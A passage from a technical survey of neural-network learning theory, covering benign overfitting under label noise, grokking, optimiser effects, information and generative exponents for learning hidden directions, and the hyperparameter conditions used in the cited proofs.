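A network can fit a flipped label only by memorising, since the signal in that sample points to the other class. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) flip each label with a small probability p, replace the activation function with an ordinary ReLU, and let the noise have a random component along μ.

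The slope of a ReLU is 1 for every active neuron, however large its projection, so growth no longer accelerates and the few leading neurons that the earlier proof relied on no longer pull ahead. Kou and colleagues show that signal and noise grow in a fixed proportion, with the signal coefficient γ of order SNR² times the sum of the positive noise coefficients ρᵢ throughout training. This happens because a neuron that responds to the noise patch of a sample with a matching label keeps responding to it.

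A rough calculation shows why a network that memorises can still predict well. Suppose each of the n memorised coefficients is about ρ, so that γ is about n·SNR²·ρ. On a new input, each memorised patch contributes about ρ/√d with a random sign, for a total of about ρ√(n/d). The signal is larger if √(nd)·SNR² exceeds 1, or equivalently if n‖μ‖⁴ exceeds σₚ⁴d. Kou and colleagues prove this threshold up to constants. Above it, the test error is at most p, which no classifier can beat, plus a term that shrinks exponentially in n‖μ‖⁴/(σₚ⁴d). Below it, the error is at least p + 0.1.

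With 1,000 samples and d = 10⁸, ignoring constants, the line for a ReLU lies at an SNR of about 0.002, whereas the rule for q = 3 puts it at 0.1. Accelerating growth protects a strong signal from the noise but leaves a weak signal at its initial size. With a ReLU, a weak signal still grows, and the memorised noise largely averages out on new inputs.

Samples with flipped labels push γ down. If the network fitted the correctly labelled samples first, their gᵢ would fall and the flipped samples could dominate the update. Kou and colleagues rule this out by showing that the gᵢ of any two samples stay within a constant factor of each other. A sample that is fitted faster has a smaller gᵢ, so its fit then improves more slowly and the others catch up. Standard bounds on test error are also of little use here, because they rely on the training and test errors being close, and the two differ by at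 least p. Kou and colleagues instead calculate the test error from the sizes of the coefficients.

An experiment tested the result on 20 samples with 10% of the labels flipped. With a signal of length 5 in 100 dimensions, the test error settled at 10%, the best possible, while the training loss approached zero.

### Memorising first and generalising later

In the two-patch model, adding the patches together gives yμ + ξ, which a linear classifier can handle. XOR clusters at ±μ₁ and ±μ₂ are harder. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies them with a constant fraction of the labels flipped and the noise added to the cluster centres rather than placed in a separate patch. After one step of gradient descent, the paper's two-layer ReLU network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but its accuracy on new data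 is close to 50%. Later in training, it still fits every training label and also classifies new data almost perfectly.

The first step is large compared with the initial weights, so it leaves the positive neurons pointing, on average, along the sum of all the yᵢxᵢ, and the negative neurons along minus that sum. Let s be the dot product of this sum with an input x. Up to a shared constant factor, the positive neurons together contribute max(0, s) and the negative neurons −max(0, −s), which add up to s. The network therefore acts as a linear classifier, even though every neuron is nonlinear.

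For a training example xᵢ, s includes the term yᵢ‖xᵢ‖², which is about d times the label. The other examples are nearly perpendicular to xᵢ, so their combined contribution is smaller and the prediction matches the label, even if that label was flipped. For a new input, s has no such term, and no linear classifier through the origin does better than chance on XOR clusters.

The later steps build up the useful directions. Among positive neurons that initially respond to slightly more examples near +μ₁ than near −μ₁, after allowing for flipped labels, the average component along μ₁ grows in proportion to the number of steps t. For a typical negative neuron, this component grows only like 1 + t√(log(n)/n), in the same units. With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, the two are about equal after one step, but after 50 steps the positive neurons' component is about 20 times as large. The same happens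 for the other three centres, and the network comes to rely on the four cluster directions.

This delay between fitting the training data and generalising is an example of grokking. Earlier explanations of grokking often relied on weight decay, but Xu and colleagues use none. In their simulations, the projections of positive neurons onto μ₁ and μ₂ had nearly the same distribution after one step, but by step 10 these neurons were clearly more aligned with μ₁. A smaller learning rate delayed both memorisation and generalisation.

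The theorem covers only the first √n steps, or 100 steps for 10,000 examples, because the proof does not show that the gᵢ of different samples stay close enough to each other after that. It also requires long cluster centres and a dimension of at least order n²‖μ‖². Frei and colleagues assumed even longer centres for the same kind of data, and their network learned the clusters without first fitting the flipped labels.

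### Changing the odds

In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) use the decomposition to ask whether a different training method can move the dividing line. They start with correct labels but flip each one with a small probability at every step. Their activation function is the squared ReLU, so q = 2. Signal and noise then both grow exponentially, and the dividing line is at n·SNR² of order 1.

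Below that threshold, ordinary gradient descent reaches a low training loss but has a test error of at least 24%. With random label flips, the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. When the label of a memorised sample is flipped, its loss jumps, and the step undoes part of the memorisation. The noise coefficients therefore fluctuate around a constant level. The signal coefficient's updates average over all the samples, only a few of which are flipped at any step, and Huang and colleagues prove that it continues to grow exponentially. With flips, the training loss never approaches zero, so comparing the two methods by training loss would favour the one that generalises worse.

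In a simulation with 200 samples in 2,000 dimensions, ordinary gradient descent memorised the noise and predicted poorly, while training with random flips steadily improved test accuracy. Here n·SNR² was 1.6, slightly above 1, so the constants hidden in "order 1" matter. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, on part of the CIFAR-10 image set with noise added to the fine detail. Random flips improved test accuracy, and the improvement grew with the amount of noise.

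The choice of optimiser can also change whether training amplifies the signal or the noise. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, prove that with large batches, Adam fits the noise and predicts poorly, even with weight decay. With small batches and suitable weight decay, it reaches a test error near zero.

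Much of the difference comes from the factor 1/n, which slows memorisation under gradient descent. Adam behaves much like sign descent, so a smaller gradient does not mean a smaller step. In the data of Tang and colleagues, the signal occupies one coordinate and each noise patch occupies s coordinates, which all move at once. With their scaling, the projection onto a noise patch grows about √s times as fast as the signal, up to logarithmic factors. When batches are small, the signal is reinforced at every step, but any given sample appears only occasionally, so its noise coordinates are reinforced in only a small fraction of the steps and weight decay shrinks them in between.

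Tang and colleagues found the same dependence on batch size when they trained two standard image networks on CIFAR-10. Adam's test error also rose sharply when the weight decay exceeded 0.05. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient, tolerated values as high as 0.5.

A similar threshold appears in networks with attention, which weight the patches of an input by learned relevance. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer trained on inputs that an adversary has altered to raise the loss. If the alterations are small compared with the signal, overfitting is benign when n·SNR² is at least of order 1. Larger alterations, up to a constant fraction of the signal's length, keep the attention weights nearly uniform. The transformer then acts as a linear model,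 and the paper's guarantee of low test error requires a larger n·SNR².

### Are perpendicular patches too convenient?

Learning the signal and memorising the noise are easy to analyse together because they hardly interact. Cao and colleagues make every noise patch exactly perpendicular to the signal, so learning one does not help the network learn the other. Real images do not separate so neatly into an object that determines the label and a background unrelated to it.

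Kou and colleagues dropped the condition that the noise be exactly perpendicular to the signal, a modest relaxation because random noise in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to the signal. The more restrictive assumption is that the noise patches are nearly perpendicular to each other, which these proofs guarantee by requiring the dimension d to be large compared with n², where n is the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so at most 3,072 of them could be mutually perpendicular. For linear classifiers, *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) shows that near-perpendicularity and mild conditions on the vectors' lengths are enough for benign overfitting. The noise therefore need not be Gaussian, but the result still relies on near-perpendicularity, which large data sets of small images do not have.

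Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that the theory predicts harmful overfitting where practical networks rarely show it. Experiments have even found that memorising unusual examples improves accuracy on new ones. Xu and Chen attribute the discrepancy to the theory's assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class. Handwritten sevens, for example, vary in different ways from handwritten zeros, so memorising a detail of one odd seven may help the network classify another.

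In their model, the noise in each class has its own pattern of correlations, so the network can classify a new sample using either the class's signal or the noise it has memorised. Using the noise works if the sample's noise is strong enough and resembles the noise of its class much more than that of other classes. Harmful overfitting occurs only if both the signal and this resemblance are too weak. The noise coefficients, which are useless in the original model, can therefore carry useful information about a class.

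The guarantee for unusual samples also depends on how many examples each class has. Adding examples to one class weakens the guarantee for the others, because memorised noise from the larger class begins to dominate. Xu and Chen suggest this explains why removing examples from a majority group can reduce errors on a minority.

Their noise is still exactly perpendicular to the signal of every class. If an irrelevant pattern were strongly correlated with the signal, the two would no longer grow independently, and the pattern could grow first, as the correlated noise coordinate did in the diagonal network.

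## How long does the search for a hidden direction take?

The simplest setting for timing the search is a Gaussian input x in d dimensions with the label y = g(u·x), where u is a hidden unit vector. In online gradient descent, each step uses one new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. The search ends at weak recovery, when a neuron's alignment m with u first reaches a constant, such as 0.5, that does not shrink as d grows.

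### The lowest order in the target

The Hermite polynomials are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on, one for each degree, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero when z is a standard Gaussian. A function g is a constant plus a weighted sum of these polynomials. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) classifies such problems by the information exponent p, the lowest degree with a nonzero weight. It is 1 for the ReLU and 2 for z² and |z|. It is 3 for z³ − 3z but only 1 for z³, because z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z.

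The exponent determines how fast the alignment grows. If the weight vector w has length 1, then w·x and u·x are Gaussians with correlation m. The kth Hermite polynomial of one, multiplied by the kth of the other, has an average proportional to mᵏ, while products of different orders average to zero. In the early phase, gradient descent increases the average of yσ(w·x), which is therefore a sum

c₁m + c₂m² + c₃m³ + …

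where cₖ is nonzero only if both the target and the activation function contain order k. If the activation function contains order p, the first surviving term is proportional to mᵖ. Its slope is proportional to m^(p−1), so one step of size η gives

m ← m + ηc m^(p−1)

for some constant c. The derivation needs c to be positive. If the target and the activation function have opposite signs at order p, and the output weight does not compensate, each step pushes the alignment back towards zero. A mismatch at higher orders does less harm. In an example from Ben Arous and colleagues, the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, and the alignment grows normally at first but stops at 0.71.

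Here t is the number of steps multiplied by ηc, and m starts at 0.01, the typical alignment when d = 10,000. With p = 1 the growth rate is constant, and m reaches 0.5 at t = 0.49. With p = 2 the rate is proportional to m, so m grows exponentially and reaches 0.5 at t = 3.9. With p = 3 the rate is proportional to m², and m reaches 0.5 at t = 98. If the dimension is a hundred times larger, m starts at 0.001. The time to reach 0.5 then hardly changes for p = 1, but rises to 6.2 for p = 2 and to 998 for p = 3.

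### The price of noisy gradients

These times assume the population gradient. The gradient from a single example is proportional to x, whose length is about √d, or 100 when d = 10,000. For p = 3, the gradient's average component along u is only about 0.0001 at the start. Almost all of each step is therefore noise, nearly perpendicular to both w and u.

The noise adds a perpendicular step of length η√d, which increases the length of w from 1 to about 1 + η²d/2. Rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks m by the fraction η²d/2. The signal raises m by the fraction ηc m^(p−2), so m grows overall only if η is smaller than about m^(p−2)/d, ignoring constants. When p is 2 or more, this limit is tightest at the start, where m is 1/√d, and equals d^(−p/2). When p is 1, it is tightest at the end and equals 1/d.

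Dividing the growth time by the step size gives the number of examples, which is of order d for p = 1, d log d for p = 2 and d^(p−1) for larger p. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants in the last two columns:

| Information exponent | Example | Growth time t | Step size | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | 0.49 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | z² − 1 | 3.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 98 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ |
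| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 5,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹² |

A single large step needs about dᵖ examples, or 10¹² for z³ − 3z. Taking many small steps reduces this by a factor of d because each step builds on the alignment from earlier ones.

Noise also pushes m up and down directly. Over T steps these pushes add up to about η√T, which for p = 3 or more is comparable to the initial alignment. Ben Arous and colleagues control this error by accepting extra logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that the alignment stays close to zero throughout when there are fewer examples than the table's scalings and the step size is in the range the theorem covers.

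After weak recovery, reaching almost perfect alignment takes only about d more examples, whatever the exponent. For z³ − 3z in 10,000 dimensions, that is roughly 0.01% of the data. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples to learn z² from random starts and 90 million to learn z³ − 3z. Runs differed in when the alignment began to rise sharply. Starting from an alignment of 0.5, they used at most 1.5 million examples for either target, and all runs stayed close to the population-gradient curve.

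### Learning x₁ to find x₂

A target can depend on several coordinates, and finding one of them can make the next easier to find. Compare x₁x₂ with x₁ + x₁x₂, where the inputs are random plus and minus ones. Take a neuron with output weight 1 and activation function σ(z) = z + z²/2, whose slope is 1 + z. In the early phase the gradient pushes wᵢ at a rate equal to the average of y(1 + w·x)xᵢ, which gives

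for x₁x₂: dw₁/dt = w₂ and dw₂/dt = w₁

for x₁ + x₁x₂: dw₁/dt = 1 + w₂ and dw₂/dt = w₁

For x₁x₂, each weight grows at a rate set by the other. If both start at 0.01, they reach 0.5 at t = 3.9, and if both start at zero, they never move. For x₁ + x₁x₂, the linear term makes w₁ grow from the beginning, and w₁ then makes w₂ grow. If both start at zero, w₁ reaches 1.18 and w₂ reaches 0.54 at t = 1.

The difference is larger for three coordinates. Any linear method on fixed features, including networks in the kernel regime, needs at least about d³ examples to learn either x₁x₂x₃ or x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Online gradient descent needs about d² examples for the product alone but only about d for the sum.

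In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) characterised the targets that a wide two-layer network can learn from order d examples. A target written as a weighted sum of products of coordinates has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, since the first four terms introduce the coordinates one at a time. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ adds two new coordinates at once. The property is necessary for learning from this many examples and almost sufficient. The exceptions are targets whose weights satisfy special relations, such as certain symmetries.

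Leap complexity extends the idea to targets without the property. The leap L is the largest number of new coordinates that any one term introduces, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for a staircase, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. With Gaussian inputs, each new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its Hermite polynomial, so x₁³ − 3x₁ also has a leap of 3. For a target that depends on one direction, the leap equals the information exponent.

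Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that online gradient descent takes about d steps when L is 1 or 2, and d^(L−1) steps when L is larger, up to logarithmic factors. They prove a version of this for certain Gaussian targets, training one layer at a time. They describe the loss as staying on a plateau while the network searches for the next group of coordinates, then dropping when it finds them. In this description, the largest leap takes most of the time. They establish this sequence only when the leaps increase in size during training.

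A simulation with 100 inputs and 300 neurons showed such plateaus. The target was x₁ plus the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, so its four terms successively added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. The network found each group in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, respectively.

By this rule, adding a term to a target can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 4 and takes about 10¹² examples to learn when d = 10,000. Adding the term x₁x₂ lowers the leap to 2 and the number of examples to roughly 10⁵.

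### Shared directions and stacked layers

Two papers from late 2026 apply the same growth equations to more structured networks. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) studies a target that sums the same function over r shifted copies of one hidden direction, as a convolutional network does. The number of copies r grows with the dimension d, but more slowly than √d.

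A network that does not use this symmetry needs about r·d^(p−1) examples when p is at least 3. Each of the r copies contributes only 1/r of the label's variance, so its signal is √r times weaker relative to the noise. Steps must then be √r times smaller, and growth at a given step size is √r times slower, so training takes r times as many examples. A network that ties its weights across the shifts needs only about d^(p−1) examples, the same as for a single direction. With d = 10,000, p = 3 and r = 10, tying the weights reduces the number of examples from about a billion to about a hundred million.

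Data augmentation works just as well. If the ordinary network trains on all r shifted versions of each example at every step, the number of examples it needs also falls to d^(p−1), up to logarithmic factors. Augmentation leaves the population gradient unchanged, but averaging over the shifts cancels part of the noise, which allows a larger step. Each step now processes r inputs, so augmentation reduces the number of examples needed but not the computation.

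For p ≥ 3, each neuron settles on the copy it was best aligned with at the start, as in the earlier races between features. A network with somewhat more than r log r neurons covers all the copies.

Dai and Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, study two hidden directions in successive layers. The input consists of d patches of d numbers each. The first layer projects every patch onto the same hidden direction and applies an activation function, and the second layer projects the d results onto another hidden direction. Online gradient descent trains both layers at once. Early in training, ignoring small errors, the alignment ρ of the first layer and the alignment χ of the second follow

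dρ/dt = aχ and dχ/dt = bρ

with positive constants a and b. These are essentially the equations for x₁x₂. The activation function has information exponent 1, which for a single layer would mean steady growth from the start, but here each layer can learn only as fast as the other lets it through. Growth is exponential, and weak recovery takes on the order of d log² d examples. Reaching an error of ε then takes about d log(1/ε) more.

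The proof requires each hidden direction to spread its weight over many coordinates, so that the second layer's input is approximately Gaussian. It also requires the exponent to be 1. With a higher exponent, the growth terms contain extra factors of the tiny initial alignments and are smaller than the approximation errors. In Dai and Bruna's simulations of that case, online training failed to learn the target.

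### A cost of the method

Online gradient descent needs about 10⁸ examples to find the hidden direction u when the label is z³ − 3z in 10,000 dimensions, but a simple calculation finds it with far fewer. The calculation averages the inputs of only those examples with labels above 2. The label exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2, which happens for 2.3% of examples, and the average of z among these is 2.37. Out of 100,000 examples, about 2,275 have labels above 2. The average of their inputs has a component of 2.37 along u and a random part of length about 2.1, which gives an alignment of 0.75.

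The calculation works because it applies a nonlinear function to the label. On fresh data, the gradient of the squared loss depends on the label only through averages of y times some function of x, which are called correlational queries. By the heuristic lower bound mentioned earlier, algorithms limited to these queries need at least about d^(p/2) examples when p is at least 2, which is a million for z³ − 3z. Gradient descent on a smoothed version of the loss reaches this bound, but no correlational method can do as well as thresholding the labels.

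Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, replaced the information exponent with one that allows for such transformations. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent of T(y) over all functions T of the label. It is never larger than the information exponent and often much smaller:

| Label | Information exponent | Generative exponent |
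|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 |
| z multiplied by unseen Gaussian noise | none | 2 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 |

For a polynomial target, the generative exponent is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, however high its degree. An even function takes the same value at z and −z, so no transformation of the label can reveal the sign of z, but a large label can still reveal that z² is large. In the third row, the label averages to zero for every z, so it has no information exponent and correlational queries give no information about the direction. Squaring the label gives z² on average, which makes the direction detectable at order 2.

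For some functions, transforming the labels doesn't help. With z²e^(−z²), a typical label could come from a value of |z| below 1 or from one above 1. These two possibilities contribute equal and opposite amounts to the average of z² − 1, whatever the label, so no transformation produces a signal below order 4.

Damian and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithm based on noisy averages of functions of x and y needs at least about d^(k/2) examples, where k is the generative exponent, and they give an algorithm that reaches this bound when k is 2 or more. For z²e^(−z²) in 10,000 dimensions, the bound is 10⁸ examples. An exhaustive search over directions would need only about d examples, but an impractical amount of computation. The bound also does not cover efficient algorithms that exploit exact algebraic structure, which can learn certain functions from fewer examples when the labels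 have no noise.

### Seeing each example twice

Gradient descent can transform labels without a change to the loss if it uses the same example more than once. As in the earlier two-step case, the first step makes the neuron's response to an example depend on that example's label, so the second step multiplies the input by a nonlinear function of the label.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two steps on the same batch of order d examples are enough to find the direction in many targets with large leaps. This disproved a conjecture in Abbe and colleagues' 2023 paper that reusing data could reduce the number of examples needed only to d^(L/2). If the target is an even function, however, the number of steps on such a batch must increase with log d, because the transformed label has exponent 2 and the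 alignment therefore grows exponentially from 1/√d.

Continuing for longer closes this gap. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) studies training that processes one example at a time and computes two successive gradients on each before discarding it. It proves that this change achieves weak recovery for every polynomial target with at most about d log² d examples. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) also reuses each batch, and shows that the network goes on to predict accurately. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of d examples when the generative exponent k is 1 or 2, and d^(k−1) when k is larger. Both results require suitable step sizes. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that if the first of the two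 steps is too small, the information exponent again determines how many examples are needed.

Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on z³ − 3z. When they trained repeatedly on one fixed data set, the network reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Online training did not reach even weak recovery with on the order of d² examples. Most training runs in practice pass over their data several times, and Arnaboldi and colleagues point out that image collections such as CIFAR contain near-duplicates. The number of examples online training needs is therefore a poor guide to how many distinct examples an ordinary training run needs.

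This mechanism does not speed up learning sparse parity. The label takes only two values, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label. The two exponents are therefore equal, and the search time for k hidden entries still scales as d^(k−1).

### Directions that appear late

For even targets, the number of examples a network needs is of order d, which could mean half an example per dimension or fifty. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) calculates this ratio for gradient descent that uses the whole data set at every step, in networks whose width stays fixed while the dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion.

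A hidden direction is easy if some function of the label, possibly combined with the other hidden directions, is linearly correlated with it, and hard otherwise. For a generic target function that stays the same when x₁ and x₂ are swapped, x₁ + x₂ is easy and x₁ − x₂ is hard. Gradient descent learns the easy directions within a fixed number of steps, under certain conditions on the network, while the network's weights stay nearly perpendicular to the hard ones.

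By then the gradient has become small, and the network is near a saddle point. With enough examples, the Hessian of the training loss has an isolated negative eigenvalue, and its eigenvector has a substantial component in the hard directions. The loss curves downwards along this eigenvector, so a small displacement along it grows by a constant factor per step. If that factor is 1.01, the displacement takes about 390 steps to grow from 0.01 to 0.5. With too few examples, no eigenvector of the Hessian points noticeably towards the hard directions, and training cannot distinguish them from other directions.

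For the label z² and a single neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 training examples per dimension. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5. When the initial weights were random, simulations in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions agreed well with the prediction. Starting instead from a direction computed by a specialised spectral method lowered the observed threshold by a factor of about five, which means that much of the gap comes from the random start. The threshold also depends on the loss, the activation function and the step size. Each neuron in a wide network has its own threshold, and the lowest one applies to the whole network.

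This second phase offers another explanation of grokking. In the XOR clusters, grokking occurred because the network first acted as a linear classifier. Montanari and Wang trained the single neuron on 87,500 examples in 5,000 dimensions. The training loss fell first, while the test loss and the neuron's alignment with the hidden direction hardly changed. Later the neuron turned towards that direction, and the gap between training and test loss closed. The theory predicts a longer delay when the number of examples is only just above the threshold, because the informative eigenvalue is then barely separated from the others.

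Montanari and Wang's proof covers the Hessian after any fixed number of steps. Escaping the saddle takes a number of steps that grows with log d, so the proof doesn't cover it. The link between the negative eigenvalue and what the network eventually learns therefore rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

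## How are the learning rate, initial weights and batch size chosen?

Each of these proofs fixes the learning rate, the size of the initial weights and the batch size before training starts. Most of these values are chosen to meet two conditions during the steps the signal needs to grow from its small initial size. The errors must not outgrow the signal, and the network's output must stay near zero because the growth equations assume it does.

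### What the errors may cost

In the simplest recursion the signal s grows by a factor of 1 + ηc at each step. Suppose that the measured gradient understates the signal by ε every time, which is the worst case. Then

s ← (1 + ηc)s − ηε

and after t steps

s = ε/c + (1 + ηc)ᵗ (s₀ − ε/c)

where s₀ is the initial signal. The signal grows only if cs₀, the initial signal gradient, is larger than the error ε. The learning rate drops out of this condition, since smaller steps carry smaller errors but the signal needs more of them. With c = 1, s₀ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, an error of 0.005 delays growth by about 7 steps. An error of 0.012 drives the signal through zero after 19 steps, and it then grows with the wrong sign.

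A batch of m examples gives an error of about 1/√m in each coordinate. If s₀ is 1/√d, the batch must therefore have more than d examples, which is more than 10,000 in 10,000 dimensions.

The noise coordinates need a separate check because there are so many of them. Together their errors have length η√(d/m) per step. The signal needs about 4.6/η steps to grow from 0.01 to 1, so if all the errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 4.6√(d/m), which again does not depend on the learning rate. If the weight vector has length 1, keeping this total below 0.5 takes a batch of about 85d examples.

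However, errors from independent batches partly cancel. Their typical total is √(4.6ηd/m), which depends on η and m only through their ratio. By this estimate, even a batch of one example is enough if η is of order 1/d, the step size that online descent uses for an information exponent of 2.

The learning rate matters here because finite steps add their own error. Glasgow starts every neuron with an output weight a of magnitude ‖w‖. Infinitely small steps would preserve this balance exactly, but a step of size η changes ‖w‖² − a² by order η². Over the log(d)/η steps of the early phase, the drift is of order η log(d). This is one reason the learning rate has an upper limit that shrinks like a power of 1/log(d).

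### Keeping the output near zero

The cap on the initial weights comes from the factor g(x) in the gradient, which is ½ when the output is zero. If the output is 0.1, g(x) is 0.475 or 0.525, depending on the label. This 5% change can matter because at d = 10,000 the signal gradient is only about 1% of the scale of the whole gradient. A crude comparison would require outputs below 1/√d.

Glasgow avoids such tiny weights by pairing each input with one that has both signal coordinates reversed and all the others unchanged. For XOR, the two inputs have the same label. If a neuron is active on both, their contributions to the gradient in the signal coordinates cancel, except for the difference between the two values of g(x). That difference is tiny because the network's output hardly depends on the signal coordinates yet. The remaining contribution comes from pairs in which the neuron is active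 on exactly one input, which make up a fraction of order 1/√d of all pairs. These pairs also supply the signal, so the error shrinks along with the signal. Initial weights of size 1/(log d)^C, for some constant C, are then small enough.

The sparse-parity proof of Kou and colleagues does not require such a cap. Their loss, 1 − y f(x), is linear in the output, so g(x) stays constant however large the output is. Each neuron trains independently of the others, and every initial weight can be +1 or −1.

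### Four sets of conditions

The table gives the conditions of four theorems, omitting some constants and logarithms. p is the number of neurons, except in the last row, where it is the number of neurons of each sign.

| Theorem | Initial weights | Learning rate | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues, tight XOR clusters | Length below a small constant times 1/√p, so that one step can outweigh them | Between two constants: large enough to align neurons in one step, small enough for stability | The whole training set, of size at least order log(p), because tight clusters give a push of constant size |
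| Glasgow, XOR | A power of 1/log(d), to keep g(x) near ½ | From d^(−C) to a power of 1/log(d): the top limits the error of finite steps, the bottom keeps their number polynomial | Fresh, slightly more than d, because the signal gradient starts near 1/√d |
| Kou and colleagues, sparse parity | Every entry ±1, because the loss is linear in the output | At most a constant, because taking signs already fixes the size of each push | Fresh, order d^(k−1), to keep sampling errors below the threshold |
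| Cao and colleagues, signal and noise patches | Between two limits: above the interference between samples, below the size at which the early phase breaks down | At most the inverse squared length of the longer patch, to keep the training loss under control | The whole training set, reused, because the theorem is about memorisation |

### One large step or many small ones

Frei and colleagues need a large first step because their proof aligns the neurons in a single update. Their initial weight vectors have length at most about 1/(C²√p), where C is a large constant. The first step has length of order η/√p, where the learning rate η is at least 1/(2√C). The step is therefore longer than the initial vector by a factor of order at least C^1.5, whatever the width.

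The upper limit on η keeps the unwanted component along the other class's direction small during the later steps. That component stays below 3η/√p, while the component along the neuron's own cluster centre reaches order 1/√p after 1/(4η) steps, however small η is. A smaller learning rate therefore makes the unwanted component smaller relative to the wanted one.

The stopping time is chosen together with these settings, so that all the hidden weights together have length at most 1 when training stops. The training inputs have length at most 2, so the output stays between −2 and 2, and g(x) stays between 0.12 and 0.88. No example then counts more than about 7.4 times as much as another in the gradient, which prevents a minority of flipped labels from dominating it.

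In Glasgow's analysis, the neurons instead grow exponentially over many steps, and each step only has to preserve a small advantage. Very small steps are therefore safe, but they require more examples. Training takes about log(d)/η steps, each with a fresh batch, so dividing the learning rate η by ten multiplies the number of examples by ten. Roughly d examples are enough only when the learning rate is near the top of its permitted range.

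### The batch size for sign descent

The batch size in Kou and colleagues' theorem follows from comparing the first gradient with its sampling error. One example contributes

k a y (w·x)^(k−1) xⱼ

to the gradient on weight j. At the start w·x is a sum of d random signs, so its typical size is √d, and the contribution has a size of about k·d^((k−1)/2). Averaging over m examples reduces the error to k·d^((k−1)/2)/√m, up to a factor that depends only on k. The population gradient is k! in size on a hidden entry and zero on the others. For the error to be smaller than the signal, m must be of order d^(k−1).

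The theorem sets the threshold for ignoring a gradient at 0.1·k!. For k = 2 and d = 100, the signal gradient is 2, the threshold is 0.2, and a single example's contribution has a standard deviation of 20. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.2, so the gradients of about a third of the noise weights would cross the threshold on the first step. With 250,000 examples, the threshold is five standard errors from zero. Training a network of 12 neurons for 138 steps creates about 160,000 chances for a noise weight's gradient to cross the threshold, and the probability that any does is below 10%. The logarithms in the theorem account for this number of chances. For k = 3, the same margin requires about 19 million examples.

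When all errors are below the threshold, rounding removes them. The rounded gradient then does not move noise weights, and it moves signal weights in good neurons exactly as the population gradient would. Errors do not accumulate from step to step, so longer training only adds chances for a bad batch.

The first steps need the largest batches. As the noise weights decay, w·x varies less, and so does the gradient. After 26 steps in this case, a batch of about 6,000 examples would give the same safety margin. The theorem still uses one batch size throughout, which keeps the proof simple and does not change the order of the total number of examples.

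### A window for the initial scale

Cao and colleagues bound the initial weights from below as well as from above. With the activation function zᑫ, the outcome depends on the initial projections, so other effects must not outweigh them. One such effect comes from the overlap between noise patches, since two of them in d dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√d. When a neuron memorises n samples, this overlap can shift its projection onto any one patch by about n/√d. The lower bound requires the typical initial projection onto the longer of the signal and noise patches to exceed the same n/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

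For q = 3, the upper limit on that projection is 1/(p²n), which is much tighter than is needed to keep the output small. A plausible reason is that the slower-growing of signal and noise must also stay small through the long second stage, when it keeps growing at a rate that depends on its size.

Both limits can be satisfied only if n/√d is below 1/(p²n), or equivalently if d exceeds p⁴n⁴, which is the theorem's condition on the dimension. With 10 neurons of each sign and 100 samples, both limits equal 0.0001 at d = 10¹², so d must be larger than that. The theorem requires such a large dimension to make the two limits compatible, which doesn't imply that the network itself needs so many inputs.

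### When a condition fails

If the initial weights are too large, the network can end up in the kernel regime, where learning XOR provably takes about d² examples. But nobody has proved that a network fails as soon as its initial weights exceed Glasgow's limit. Zhou and colleagues' proof for another task starts from weight vectors of length 1, so small initial weights are not always necessary.

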